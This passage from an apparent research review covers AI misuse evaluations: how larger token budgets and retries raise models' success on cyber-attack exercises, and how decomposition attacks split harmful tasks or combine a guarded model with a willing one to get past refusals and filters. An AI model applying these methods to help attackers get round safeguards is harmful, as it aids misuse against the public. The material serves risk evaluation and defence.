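Even the smaller gain of 9 points depends on somebody recognising a correct answer. Under both sets of rules, a run counted as solved if any submission in it was correct, even one the model later abandoned. When the researchers instead scored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission, success rates fell on most tests. They fell most on HealthBench, where models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that another model could pick out many of the better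 answers on some tests.

Often only the first few attempts helped much. Models achieved 90% of their total gain from resubmission within three submissions on FrontierMath and HealthBench, but took 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on every test except TerminalBench ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. These runs still had tokens left, so giving them a larger budget would have changed little.

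### One long run or several short ones

A token budget can cover one long run or several short ones, and the better choice depends on the task. Suppose the budget is 10 million tokens, enough for one run of 10 million or ten runs of 1 million. If a task takes at least 2 million tokens to finish, all ten short runs will fail. Another task might take only 100,000 tokens but depend mostly on starting with the right idea, which happens 20% of the time. Ten short runs then give an 89% chance of success, while a single long run may use most of its tokens on a bad idea.

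McFadyen and colleagues estimated this trade-off from their existing runs. For the same total budget, they compared one run at the full limit with ten runs at a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. The last column gives the total budget at which ten short runs began to do better than one long run.

| Test | One long run | Ten short runs | Short runs better from about |
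|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |

Fresh starts helped most on the two question-and-answer tests. On the other three, the model has to write programs, run them and build on the results, and a short run often ends before the model has made much progress. Short runs overtook the long one only near the top of the tested range. The newest models gained least from fresh starts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long run.

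Some of the apparent gain from short runs could come from grading errors, because ten runs give a lenient grader ten chances to accept a wrong answer. McFadyen and colleagues checked a sample of the grades with two stronger models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the original grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers, far too few to explain the result. On HealthBench it made large errors, but it scored replies too high about as often as too low, and the researchers expect such errors to cancel out. That is doubtful when one success in ten runs is enough, because a score that is too high in any run can turn a failure into a success, and a score that is too low in another run doesn't reverse it. The 28-point gain on HealthBench is therefore probably an overestimate.

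### Larger budgets on cyber tasks

In the AISI exercises, all ten models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, had already described this pattern. Until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because models stopped making progress early. The newer models could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have counted those tasks as failures.

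The success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore raised it about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but took ten times as many extra tokens. Even so, a run at the 50-million limit cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

At that average, five runs at each of 71 exercises would cost an evaluator about $3,550 per model. An attacker who wants to succeed at one task could make five runs for $50. An evaluator may therefore have good reasons to set a limit that would not stop an attacker.

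Spending more on each run eventually becomes wasteful. To find that point, Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. Suppose runs cost $1 each under a small limit and succeed 10% of the time, which makes $10 per success. A larger limit raises the cost to $3 per run and the success rate to 50%, or $6 per success. A still larger limit raises them to $9 and 60%, or $15 per success, because most of the extra money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. On the difficult tasks that AISI and Irregular examined, the cost per success fell and then rose in this way. Someone who can restart freely would do best to stop each run near the limit with the lowest cost per success and begin again. But that limit can be well below the one with the highest success rate, which an attacker with plenty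 of money may prefer.

The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a network, tests whether a model can complete a long chain of dependent steps. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) used it to compare seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which took no technical skill from the operator, increased progress by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A 59% increase on 9.8 steps would be just under 16, or about half of the 32 steps. The best single run completed 22 steps, which the researchers equate to about 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack.

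Later models completed the full attack on The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human roughly 20 hours. AISI reports that no model could do so with a budget below 30 million tokens. Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Claude Mythos Preview to test. McFadyen and colleagues report that the newer version was the first model to complete both The Last Ones and a second simulation, of an industrial control system. No model in the earlier comparison had got past three of the second simulation's seven steps. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have seen every model make partial progress on The Last Ones but none complete it.

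### Why fixed budgets cut off the longest tasks first

Evaluators often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take. AISI uses a rate of 80%. For the strongest models it tested on cyber exercises, AISI estimates a horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. These figures come from a curve fitted to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, so they are less exact than a direct count of tasks solved.

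The budget has such a large effect because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own cyber exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and found the successful run by any model that used the fewest tokens on each task. When the time a human would need doubled, the number of tokens needed rose by a factor of between about 1.6 and 2. Because AISI used the most efficient run for each task, the increase suggests that longer tasks require more tokens, not that models waste more on them.

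As a model's token budget shrinks, failures appear first among the longest tasks. Suppose a model needs a million tokens for every hour of human work and has a budget of 2.5 million. It could finish a ten-minute task with enough tokens left for many more attempts. It would have just enough for a task of two and a half hours, so one wrong turn would leave it short. A ten-hour task would need 10 million tokens, so the model could not finish it even if it could do every part.

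However, factors other than tokens also limit the horizon. A budget 20 times as large raised the estimate only about sevenfold, whereas the relationship AISI measured implies an increase of at least 20 times if tokens were the only limit. The measurements include only tasks that some model has solved. AISI notes that individual tasks vary widely around the trend and that it has tested the relationship only in cyber and software work.

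### Why newer models gain more

A larger budget helps only if the model can still do useful work late in a run. According to AISI, older models often lost track of what they had done, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long periods, so extra tokens mostly added cost.

Small improvements matter so much here partly because the risk of failure compounds over many steps. Suppose an older model makes a mistake it cannot recover from in one step out of 100, and a newer model in one out of 1,000. The older model would complete a ten-step task 90% of the time, and the newer one 99%. On a 200-step task, the rates would be 13% and 82%. A budget that allows only ten steps would make the two models look nearly equal.

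McFadyen and colleagues separated the progress between model generations into three parts: how many tasks a model could solve in at least two runs, how reliably it solved them, and how many tokens it needed. They used every test except the single network task. Newer models solved more tasks on all six tests, were more reliable on five, and used fewer tokens on four. Most of the improvement came from solving more tasks and solving them more consistently. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

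The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the growth in cyber time horizons is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the old limit so that results stay comparable from year to year will therefore understate the abilities of the newest models most.

In the experiments with short runs, newer models benefited less than older ones from fresh starts, partly because they already solve more tasks in one run. They also tended to gain less from resubmission on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only six models. An attacker with a newer model would therefore tend to gain more from letting it work longer than from starting again, while the reverse would tend to hold for an older model.

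### Improving an older model for less than $36

In 2025, Wei and colleagues studied a different kind of persistence. They assumed an attacker who can change the model and the software around it, and asked how much that attacker could achieve on a small budget. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model much weaker than the leading systems of 2026. The main test had 36 exercises from InterCode, a collection drawn from a hacking competition for high-school students. They kept another 54 for practice.

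They tried five ways of improving the results:

- making more attempts at the same task;
- allowing more steps within each attempt;
- having the model rewrite its instructions for a task after each failure;
- training the model further on its own successful practice runs;
- having the model redesign the procedure it follows, using its practice scores.

None of these involved help from a person or a stronger model. The budget was eight hours of computing on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, and those hours cost less than $36 in total. With one attempt per task, the original set-up solved 58% of the exercises. The best result within the budget was at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

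Part of that gain comes from the scoring method. The starting figure is pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, while the best results count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. This is the right comparison for an attacker who can restart and recognise success, as cyber tasks often allow. The gain does not mean that the model became 40% better at a single attempt.

Rewriting the instructions improved results the most, more than simple repetition did. After a failed attempt, the model needed only one extra step to review what had gone wrong and add guidance for the next attempt. Because each attempt could benefit from earlier failures, a pass@k calculated from independent attempts would have underestimated this method's results.

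A moderate amount of further training, on only 33 successful practice runs, improved the model's results on new exercises for every number of attempts tested. After twice as much training, the model did better on its first attempt at the practice exercises, but its attempts became more alike, and it solved fewer tasks when allowed many attempts. Redesigning the procedure also raised the average score, but scores varied a great deal between versions because a single overall practice score gave the model little information about what to change.

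### When a failed attempt changes the situation

Most of the methods that worked well for Wei and colleagues require a fresh start after each failure, which is impossible in a stateful environment, where the effects of past actions persist. Someone repairing an antique clock can practise on other clocks for months, but a broken spring in the original stays broken. Similarly, a computer network may begin recording activity more closely after a failed attempt.

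Whether the attacker can restart the task changes which methods are useful. Wei and colleagues distinguish computing power used for preparation from computing power used on the task itself. When the attacker can restart freely, working on the task itself is effective and takes little computing power, since the attacker can repeat attempts and learn from each one. Without restarts, most of the effort has to go into preparation, through practice on other tasks, more training or a better procedure. Preparation takes far more computing power, because the attacker must first build a set of practice tasks and then test each change on it. Within a small computing budget, the possible gain was therefore smaller without restarts.

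Taking more steps within the single attempt may still help, but an early mistake can rule out the approaches that would have succeeded. Wei and colleagues therefore want separate risk assessments for the two kinds of environment.

McFadyen and colleagues use "stateful" differently, for tasks in which files and programs persist during a run. The evaluators begin each run with a clean copy, so their models still get restarts that a real target may not allow. The same is true of The Last Ones, where five runs at a simulated network show how often a model succeeds from a fresh start. An intruder who fails once in a real network may not get another chance to start fresh. When a target doesn't allow restarts, the average number of steps completed is a better guide than the best run.

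### Cases in which spending more bought little

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that regularly ran out of tokens but did no better with more. Government bodies from several countries tested two open models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on 40 professional-level exercises called Cybench and 79 easier ones from InterCode. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

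On Cybench, doubling the token limit to 5 million barely changed Model E's success rate of about 10%, even though the model had reached the old limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. Seah and colleagues attribute this to an inefficient strategy, in which Model E kept using tokens without getting closer to a solution. Model F usually stopped long before the limit and succeeded at a broadly similar rate. Both models' success rates had nearly levelled off before 1 million tokens. Testers therefore have to raise the limit to find out whether more tokens would help, because how often a model runs out is a poor guide.

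On InterCode, the same models had much to gain from retries, though little from longer runs. Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 57% of the tasks, and Model E did so on 49%. A single attempt could easily have failed on any of these tasks, but a person with ten attempts and a way to check the results would have solved them all.

The testers also added general advice to the models' instructions, such as reasoning step by step, and found no significant effect. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that rewriting the instructions helped, because their model received new guidance based on its own failure at the task, whereas Models E and F received the same advice for every task.

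The exercise is weak evidence against the larger gains AISI reported, because it only doubled the budget, while the estimate of 14 hours used a twentyfold increase, and because the two models solved very few of the harder tasks at any budget. The results are consistent with AISI's account of older models, which stopped making progress early.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured budgets in dollars and compared attacking with defending. Models attempted 39 Cybench exercises for attack, and for defence they searched security records to answer 31 questions about two past incidents at an invented company. In July 2026 the researchers were still adding runs with newly released models.

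On the attack exercises, DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open model, solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80 per task and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. On the defence questions, raising its limit from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made about 11% more tool calls. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that success in defence depends more on choosing the right searches than on the amount of reasoning. The strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 tool calls per question.

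The comparison doesn't establish that attack and defence respond differently to larger budgets, because the defence experiment began at the spending limit where the attack experiment ended. The attack results might also have levelled off above $2.10, and additional successes were already becoming more expensive. The researchers calculated that DeepSeek v4 Flash solved tasks for about $1.03 each under the lower limit, while the additional tasks it solved under the higher limit cost about $4.60 each. The defence questions had also been public for years, and some models could answer a substantial share of them from memory, without looking at the records, so a larger budget would not have helped with those questions.

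Refusals also affected the attack results. Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 of its runs at the attack exercises, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused in about 91% of its runs, so their scores of 0% and 9.4% are almost useless as measures of ability. A larger budget for the same request would not have changed that, because the researchers ended each run at the first refusal they detected.

AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when a model can check its work and recover from mistakes, and less when feedback is missing, delayed or unreliable. The results for cyber exercises, mathematics and HealthBench fit this. Model E fits less well. It wasted its tokens on capture-the-flag exercises even though they give clear feedback, so a model also has to be good enough to use the feedback it gets.

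### What a human operator would change

In all of these runs, software restarted the task, passed on the feedback and stopped when the budget ran out, with no person guiding the model. The results therefore measure how much a model working alone gains from more attempts and larger budgets, and they only suggest what a person working with the model might gain.

Some of the failures look easy for a person to correct. Somebody watching a model submit the same answer three times could suggest another approach, look up a missing fact or give the problem to a different model. A person can also remember earlier runs and describe them to a model that starts afresh, which would otherwise have no record of them. The success of rewritten instructions in the experiment by Wei and colleagues shows that even a short note about an earlier failure can help more than another blind attempt. McFadyen and colleagues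 describe their methods as deliberately simple and expect better ones to achieve more.

But the experiments were easier than an attacker's situation in several ways. The tasks were well defined, the evaluators supplied working software and clean copies, and in many runs a scoring program immediately reported whether the model had succeeded. A novice may not know which attempt to continue and may steer the model away from a correct answer. In the biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them. An operator could therefore increase or reduce the gain from more attempts and larger budgets compared with these runs, depending on what the operator knows and whether the task gives a clear sign of success.

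## Experiments that split a harmful task and combine models

In the experiments on larger budgets, each model worked alone on the whole task. An attacker can also split the task, asking a model for one part at a time and giving some parts to a different model. Since 2024, researchers have measured what these decomposition attacks add, nearly always using software instead of a human attacker. Typically, one model splits the task, a model with safeguards answers the parts, and a model that doesn't refuse combines the answers.

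### What an attacker can infer from all the answers

Most safety tests check a model's answers one at a time. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, argue that evaluators should instead measure what an attacker can infer from all the answers together.

Suppose the robot shop has told its sales assistant never to reveal the battery capacity of its own robot, and a competitor wants to learn it. The competitor asks how long the robot runs on one charge and how much power it draws, which honest customers also ask. The assistant answers two hours and 50 watts, and the competitor multiplies the two to get 100 watt-hours. Neither answer breaks the rule. Safeguards that judge each request alone miss this pattern because the purpose is visible only when the requests are seen together.

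Glukhov and colleagues measure the leak by how far the answers move the attacker's belief towards the correct answer:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the attacker assigns to the correct answer before and after asking. If the competitor thought four battery sizes were equally likely and is now 90% sure of the right one, the leakage is 0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.25), or 1.15 with natural logarithms. Multiplying by p_after keeps tiny gains in probability from scoring high. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but they score 1.98 and 0.02. Like uplift, the measure includes a baseline, which is what the attacker already believed.

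The shop could stop the competitor only by withholding the running time or the power draw, and honest customers need both. Glukhov and colleagues prove a general version of this trade-off. If a safeguard limits how much any single answer can leak, and the answers are independent given what the attacker already knows, the total limit is the sum of the individual limits, so 20 answers can leak up to 20 times as much as one. If the answers are not independent, the total limit needs an extra term for the connections between them. To keep the total within 0.1 over 20 independent answers, the shop would have to limit each one to 0.005, and that stricter limit would also apply to a customer with only one question.

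The theorems also limit how much an honest user can learn under such a safeguard. Roughly, the user can learn a lot only if the knowledge they want doesn't follow from the knowledge the safeguard protects. The safeguard would therefore restrict what a user can learn about whether the robot will last the afternoon, but not about its colours. The theorems don't establish how much less useful a real assistant would be, since that depends on how much leakage its developer accepts and how much attackers already know.

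The experiment used 744 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public set meant as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Small open models acted as the attacker and questioned larger models behind automatic filters, which would have blocked the original questions. On average, splitting a question moved the attacker closer to the correct answer than PAIR did, an automated method that keeps rewording a request. Splitting also turned some wrong answers into right ones, so the gain was more than added confidence. But choosing the right answer from a list doesn't show that an attacker could complete a harmful project.

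### A capable model and a willing one

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early demonstration that two models together can do tasks that neither does alone. They argue that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. An attacker can give the difficult part to a guarded model and the harmful part to a weaker model that does not refuse it. The guarded model then never produces anything its developer has prohibited, so better refusal training would not necessarily help.

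The main experiment used 300 tasks, made by pairing each of 100 programming questions with three possible security flaws. Each task was to write a program that deliberately contained the flaw. The guarded models, three versions of Claude 3, nearly always refused when given the whole task. Five open models attempted it but often couldn't write a working program. In the combined set-up, a Claude model wrote a sound program and an open model added the flaw.

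Jones and colleagues tested each model alone on the whole task and also had it do both parts of the split task itself, because splitting might have helped even without a second model. The table gives success rates for the open models, alone and combined with Claude 3 Opus, the most capable of the three. Opus scored zero on its own, whether or not the researchers split the task.

| Open model | Alone, whole task | Alone, both parts | With Claude 3 Opus |
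|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

The best-known result is for Llama 2 70B, which went from under 4% to about 43% when combined with a second model. Neither model came close to that when it did both parts of the task, so the gain must come from combining the two and not from splitting alone. Other pairs gained much less, with Llama 2 13B reaching only 4%. Mixtral gained six points with Opus, which could be chance given the reported errors, and did slightly worse with the smallest Claude model than it did alone.

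The size of the willing model did not reliably predict how much the combination helped. Llama 2 7B did better in combination than the larger 13B version, and Mistral 7B did better than the larger Mixtral. The willing model has to change a program it didn't write without breaking it, which may take a different skill from writing one. An evaluator who wants to know what a new model adds would therefore have to test it with several other models, and repeat the test when new ones appear.

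A second experiment used 130 requests for hacking programs. These tasks had no obvious division, so the weaker model had to generate related harmless tasks itself. It then used the guarded model's solutions as examples. With Opus as the partner, Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8% to 21.5%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 2.3% to 5.4%. The two experiments used different tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but the larger gains in the first may be partly due to a person having divided the tasks well.

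GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and did what the task required, because Jones and colleagues had about 12,000 outputs and considered expert checking too expensive. They still expect the main result to hold, since the rise from 3% to 43% is large and they did not try to tailor the outputs to GPT-4's grading. A third experiment, on explicit images, supports this expectation because the researchers labelled the images themselves, without knowing which set-up had produced each one. Combined models succeeded on 14%, 30% and 54% of three sets of requests, compared with at most 4%, 2% and 12% for single models.

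### Fifty questions that a weak model can't answer

A second model is useful only if the willing one can't do the whole task. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) builds this condition into its test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. It defines uplift as the attack's success rate minus the success rate of a weak, willing model that gets the question directly. The result is in percentage points, while Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio.

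Existing tests did not fit the definition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker had no need to split them for these models. In the experiment by Glukhov and colleagues, separate filters had created the obstacle. Brown and colleagues also note that newer guarded models did not refuse the example tasks from the experiments of Jones and colleagues. They therefore made new questions in four stages:

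1. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions to make them more clearly harmful, which gave 4,800 candidates.
2. Three strong models that were willing to answer, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, had to agree on the answer. This left 4,042 questions, and the shared answer became the answer key.
3. Claude Sonnet had to refuse the question, which left 1,227.
4. Two weaker models had to get the question wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 questions in biology. A separate group of cybersecurity questions is not part of the main results.

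For each question, the attacking software could query the guarded model 12 times. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, split the question and used the replies to choose an answer. For an improved version, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on only harmless examples to split questions better. The table gives the share of the 50 questions answered correctly.

| Guarded model | Asked directly | Question split | Split by the improved version |
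|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

The models with the lowest direct scores gained most from splitting. GPT-5's score rose from about 1% to between 45% and 51%, while o3-mini, which already answered most of the questions directly, barely improved. We would expect this if splitting mainly gets around refusals. Splitting lowered accuracy on the original WMDP questions, which also fits this explanation.

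Refusals still partly protected GPT-5, which answered only 48% of the parts (Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%). Splitting the questions for GPT-5 therefore produced fewer correct answers than asking o3-mini directly, although GPT-5 is newer and more capable. Splitting got past GPT-5's refusals far better than other methods did, but those methods worked at least as well on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini.

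Refusal also depends on the user's stated purpose. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) compares openly malicious requests with separate tasks worded in harmless terms. It reports that answers to the harmless version were rated 0.86 points more usable on average, and at least 0.41 points more usable for every model. For Claude Sonnet 4, the average rose from 1.25 to 2.03. The comparison shows how much more help the models gave, but not whether anyone could have combined that help into a working fraud.

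### How the test's design affects the gain

GPT-5's rise from 1% to about 50% overstates its uplift, even by the definition of Brown and colleagues, because the questions are multiple choice and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If each question has four options, as in WMDP, guessing gets about 25%, so a model that refuses nearly everything scores far below chance. An attacker who receives a refusal can still guess. The weak model alone scored close to chance. Measured from the weak model's score, the uplift is about 20 points with the basic version and 26 with the improved one, instead of 44 and 49.

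The weak model's low score is also partly a result of how the questions were selected. The last filter removed every question that the weaker models could answer with any regularity, so these models were bound to do badly on the rest. The filter kept only about 4% of the questions that Claude had refused. If the weaker models had been guessing among the four options, it would have kept about 63%, which is the chance that a guesser gets at least four of five runs wrong. The weaker models could evidently answer many of the refused questions, and an attacker had little need of a guarded model for those.

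As a hypothetical example, if splitting added 20 points on the hardest 4% of refused questions and nothing on the other 96%, it would add 0.8 points overall. The 20-point figure would still be correct. Brown and colleagues wanted to find tasks on which a guarded model could make a difference, and those may be the most dangerous ones. But their result shows only how much an attack can add where there is room for a gain, not how often an attacker would be in that position.

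Two of the three strong models that had to agree on each answer, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are also open models that were willing to answer. Both had to match the answer key on every question, so somebody able to run either one could have asked it directly and, judging by the run used for the filter, got almost every question right. The uplift from splitting questions for GPT-5 would be negative if measured against DeepSeek-V3 instead of Qwen2.5-7B. Brown and colleagues justify the weak baseline by pointing out that open models have usually been at least six months behind the best closed ones. That is reasonable for tasks at the limit of what the best models can do, but these 50 questions are easier than that.

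The answer key is also a consensus of three models, not of experts, so an error that all three share would count as correct. With only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way as an estimate of performance on similar questions. There is some evidence that the questions measure real ability. Across ten models that rarely refuse, scores on this set had a rank correlation of 0.94 with general skill in biology, compared with 0.11 for the biology questions in WMDP.

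### Larger models give more useful parts

Multiple-choice questions can't show whether the combined answer would be useful in practice. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (August 2026), Liao, Wang and colleagues had software write complete answers to 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of 12 areas such as fraud, privacy and cybersecurity.

One experiment tested whether more capable models make decomposition attacks more effective. Only the model that answered the parts changed between runs. A fixed, mid-sized model with its refusals removed split every goal into five neutral questions. The tested model answered each question in one to three sentences without seeing the others. The fixed model then received the goal and all five answers and wrote the final text. Each tested model answered 3,000 questions in total.

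Four other models judged the final texts in pairs and chose the one that gave more practical help towards the goal. They didn't know which model had supplied the answers. Liao and colleagues left out cases where fewer than three of the four judges preferred the same text.

In both open-model families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, texts based on larger models' answers won more often. The comparison between families is less clear, partly because of refusals. DeepSeek's model completely refused 11% of the questions, and its texts did comparatively badly. GPT-5.2 completely refused only 2% and partially refused another 19%, and its texts remained competitive. A partial refusal can still contain something the combining model can use, which a simple count of refusals doesn't measure.

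These win rates only rank the models, and a text can win every comparison and still not work. The main comparison also has no baseline in which the combining model writes the text without the tested model's answers. The combining model was given the goal and may have supplied much of the content itself. Using it for every tested model is fair for a ranking but doesn't show how much the answers added. Some pairs of judges agreed poorly, and Liao and colleagues say experts would have to review the texts before the scores could count as evidence of real harmful capability.

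### A limit on what scale can change

Liao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that larger models should provide more useful parts. They compare the real model with an imaginary reference model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. If the training data contains all the pieces of a robot design, scattered over many texts, combining the reference model's answers may sometimes produce a working design. Combining answers from a real model that closely imitates the reference should produce one about as often.

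Excess loss measures how much worse the real model is than the reference at predicting the reference's answers. It is zero if the two behave identically. The argument then has three steps:

1. With k separate questions, the differences between the two models add up, so the total is k × excess loss.
2. Putting both sets of answers through the same combining process can't make them easier to tell apart, so the difference between the final results is no larger than that total.
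3. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that if this difference is D, the probability of any given outcome can differ by at most √(D/2).

Together, these steps give the bound:

difference in risk ≤ √(k × excess loss / 2)

For five questions and an excess loss of 0.02, the limit is √0.05, or 0.22. If the reference model's answers would lead to a working design 30% of the time, the real model's would do so between 8% and 52% of the time. For an excess loss of 0.4, the limit is 1, and the bound is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The bound also gets weaker with more questions. With 20 questions instead of five, an excess loss of 0.02 gives a limit of 0.45.

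This formula uses the excess loss over a complete answer, whereas developers usually report loss per token. An excess of only 0.004 per token adds up to 0.4 over a 100-token answer. The bound may therefore be uninformative for answers of ordinary length, even for a very good model.

Even a tight bound would not show that risk rises as models grow, because it limits the difference between a model's risk and the reference risk in both directions. A better model's risk might fall toward the reference risk. If the training data lacks the necessary pieces, the reference risk may be close to zero, and a model that imitates the data better would also have a risk close to zero. Refusal training also moves a model away from the patterns in its training data. Liao and colleagues therefore present the bound as conditional, and evidence that larger models help more has to come from experiments.

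In an experiment with harmless material, the researchers broke 100 how-to instructions from WikiHow into separate facts, added the facts to a collection of training text and left out the original instructions. Of the small models they trained on this text, the larger ones gave the missing instructions a higher probability. This suggests that larger models are better at connecting scattered facts. But the researchers supplied the instructions and measured the probability each model gave them. Giving correct instructions a high probability is much easier for a model than writing them unaided.

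### Tasks that agents carry out

When a model acts as an agent, an attacker can ask it for actions instead of information, and a program can often check the resulting changes to a computer system. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses such checks in DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks in a simulation of a company's computer systems. The agent has access to databases, shared files, a chat service and a code repository, and a task involves between two and three of these on average. The tasks include financial crime and tampering with records.

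GPT-4o split each task into three to nine subtasks, six on average. The agent received them one at a time, and the researchers cleared its memory between subtasks. The files and database entries it created stayed in place, so later subtasks could use the results of earlier ones. After each whole task, the researchers restored the systems to their original state.

Every task has a list of checkpoints, such as whether a particular entry is in the database at the end. Programs alone decided about 75% of the checkpoints. For another 13%, a program retrieved a document or message and GPT-4o judged its content. For the remaining 12%, GPT-4o judged the record of the agent's actions. GPT-4o agreed with one of the researchers on 91% of a sample of 150 checkpoints that involved it. A task counted as a success only if it passed every checkpoint.

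Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven agents. Six refused most of the tasks when given each task whole: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3. The seventh, the small open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused much less often.

| Result | Six agents, whole task | Six agents, split task | Qwen3-Coder-30B, whole task | Qwen3-Coder-30B, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
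| Refused | 88–96% | 6–17% | 24% | 2% |
| Fully succeeded | at most 3% | 43–68% | 16% | 32% |

Fewer refusals could account for most of the gain for the six agents, but probably not for Qwen3-Coder-30B. It attempted 76% of the whole tasks and succeeded on 16% of all of them, or about 21% of those it attempted. It succeeded on about 33% of the split tasks it attempted. Unless the refused tasks were much easier than the rest, splitting also made the work easier. Brown and colleagues found the opposite on questions that models answered willingly. A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4o had already planned the order of the work, and a plan helps an agent operating several services more than a model answering one question.

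Split tasks usually failed because the agent made mistakes in using the services. Refusals caused the other 3% to 32% of failures, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5 mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the records of these runs and attributed the failures to overthinking. They ran the larger models only once, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the result suggests that a more capable model isn't always more useful to an attacker.

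As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed. It refused none of them but passed only 6% of the checkpoints and completed no task, so removing refusals from a weak model was not enough. The researchers didn't give this model the split tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the success depended on a strong agent and how much on GPT-4o's plan. They also didn't test a helpful-only version of a strong agent on the whole tasks, which would have shown whether splitting recovers all of the ability that refusals hide.

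The researchers also wrote the tasks to divide into harmless steps, so DecompBench is a good test of how agents respond to such steps but doesn't reliably indicate how many harmful projects can be split this way. However, the agents could not retry a failed task from the start, so an attacker who could might succeed more often than these figures suggest.

### Who puts the parts together

An attacker who uses retries and splitting still has to combine the parts, and these experiments cover only simple ways of doing so. The table shows what combined the parts and what judged whether the result succeeded.

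| Study | What combined the parts | What decided success |
|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues | A small model choosing from listed answers | The published answer key |
| Jones and colleagues, programs | A weaker model editing or writing code | GPT-4 |
| Brown and colleagues | A small model choosing from listed answers | An answer three models agreed on |
| Liao and colleagues | A model of moderate size writing a text | Four other models |
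| Kothamasu and colleagues | The agent, using files left by earlier steps | Mostly programs |

Choosing from a list requires the least integration. To pick one of four batteries, the builder of the laundry robot may need only a few facts about power draw and running time to rule out the other three. Designing the whole robot also means making the other parts fit the battery, so a model that picks the right battery could still fail at the design.

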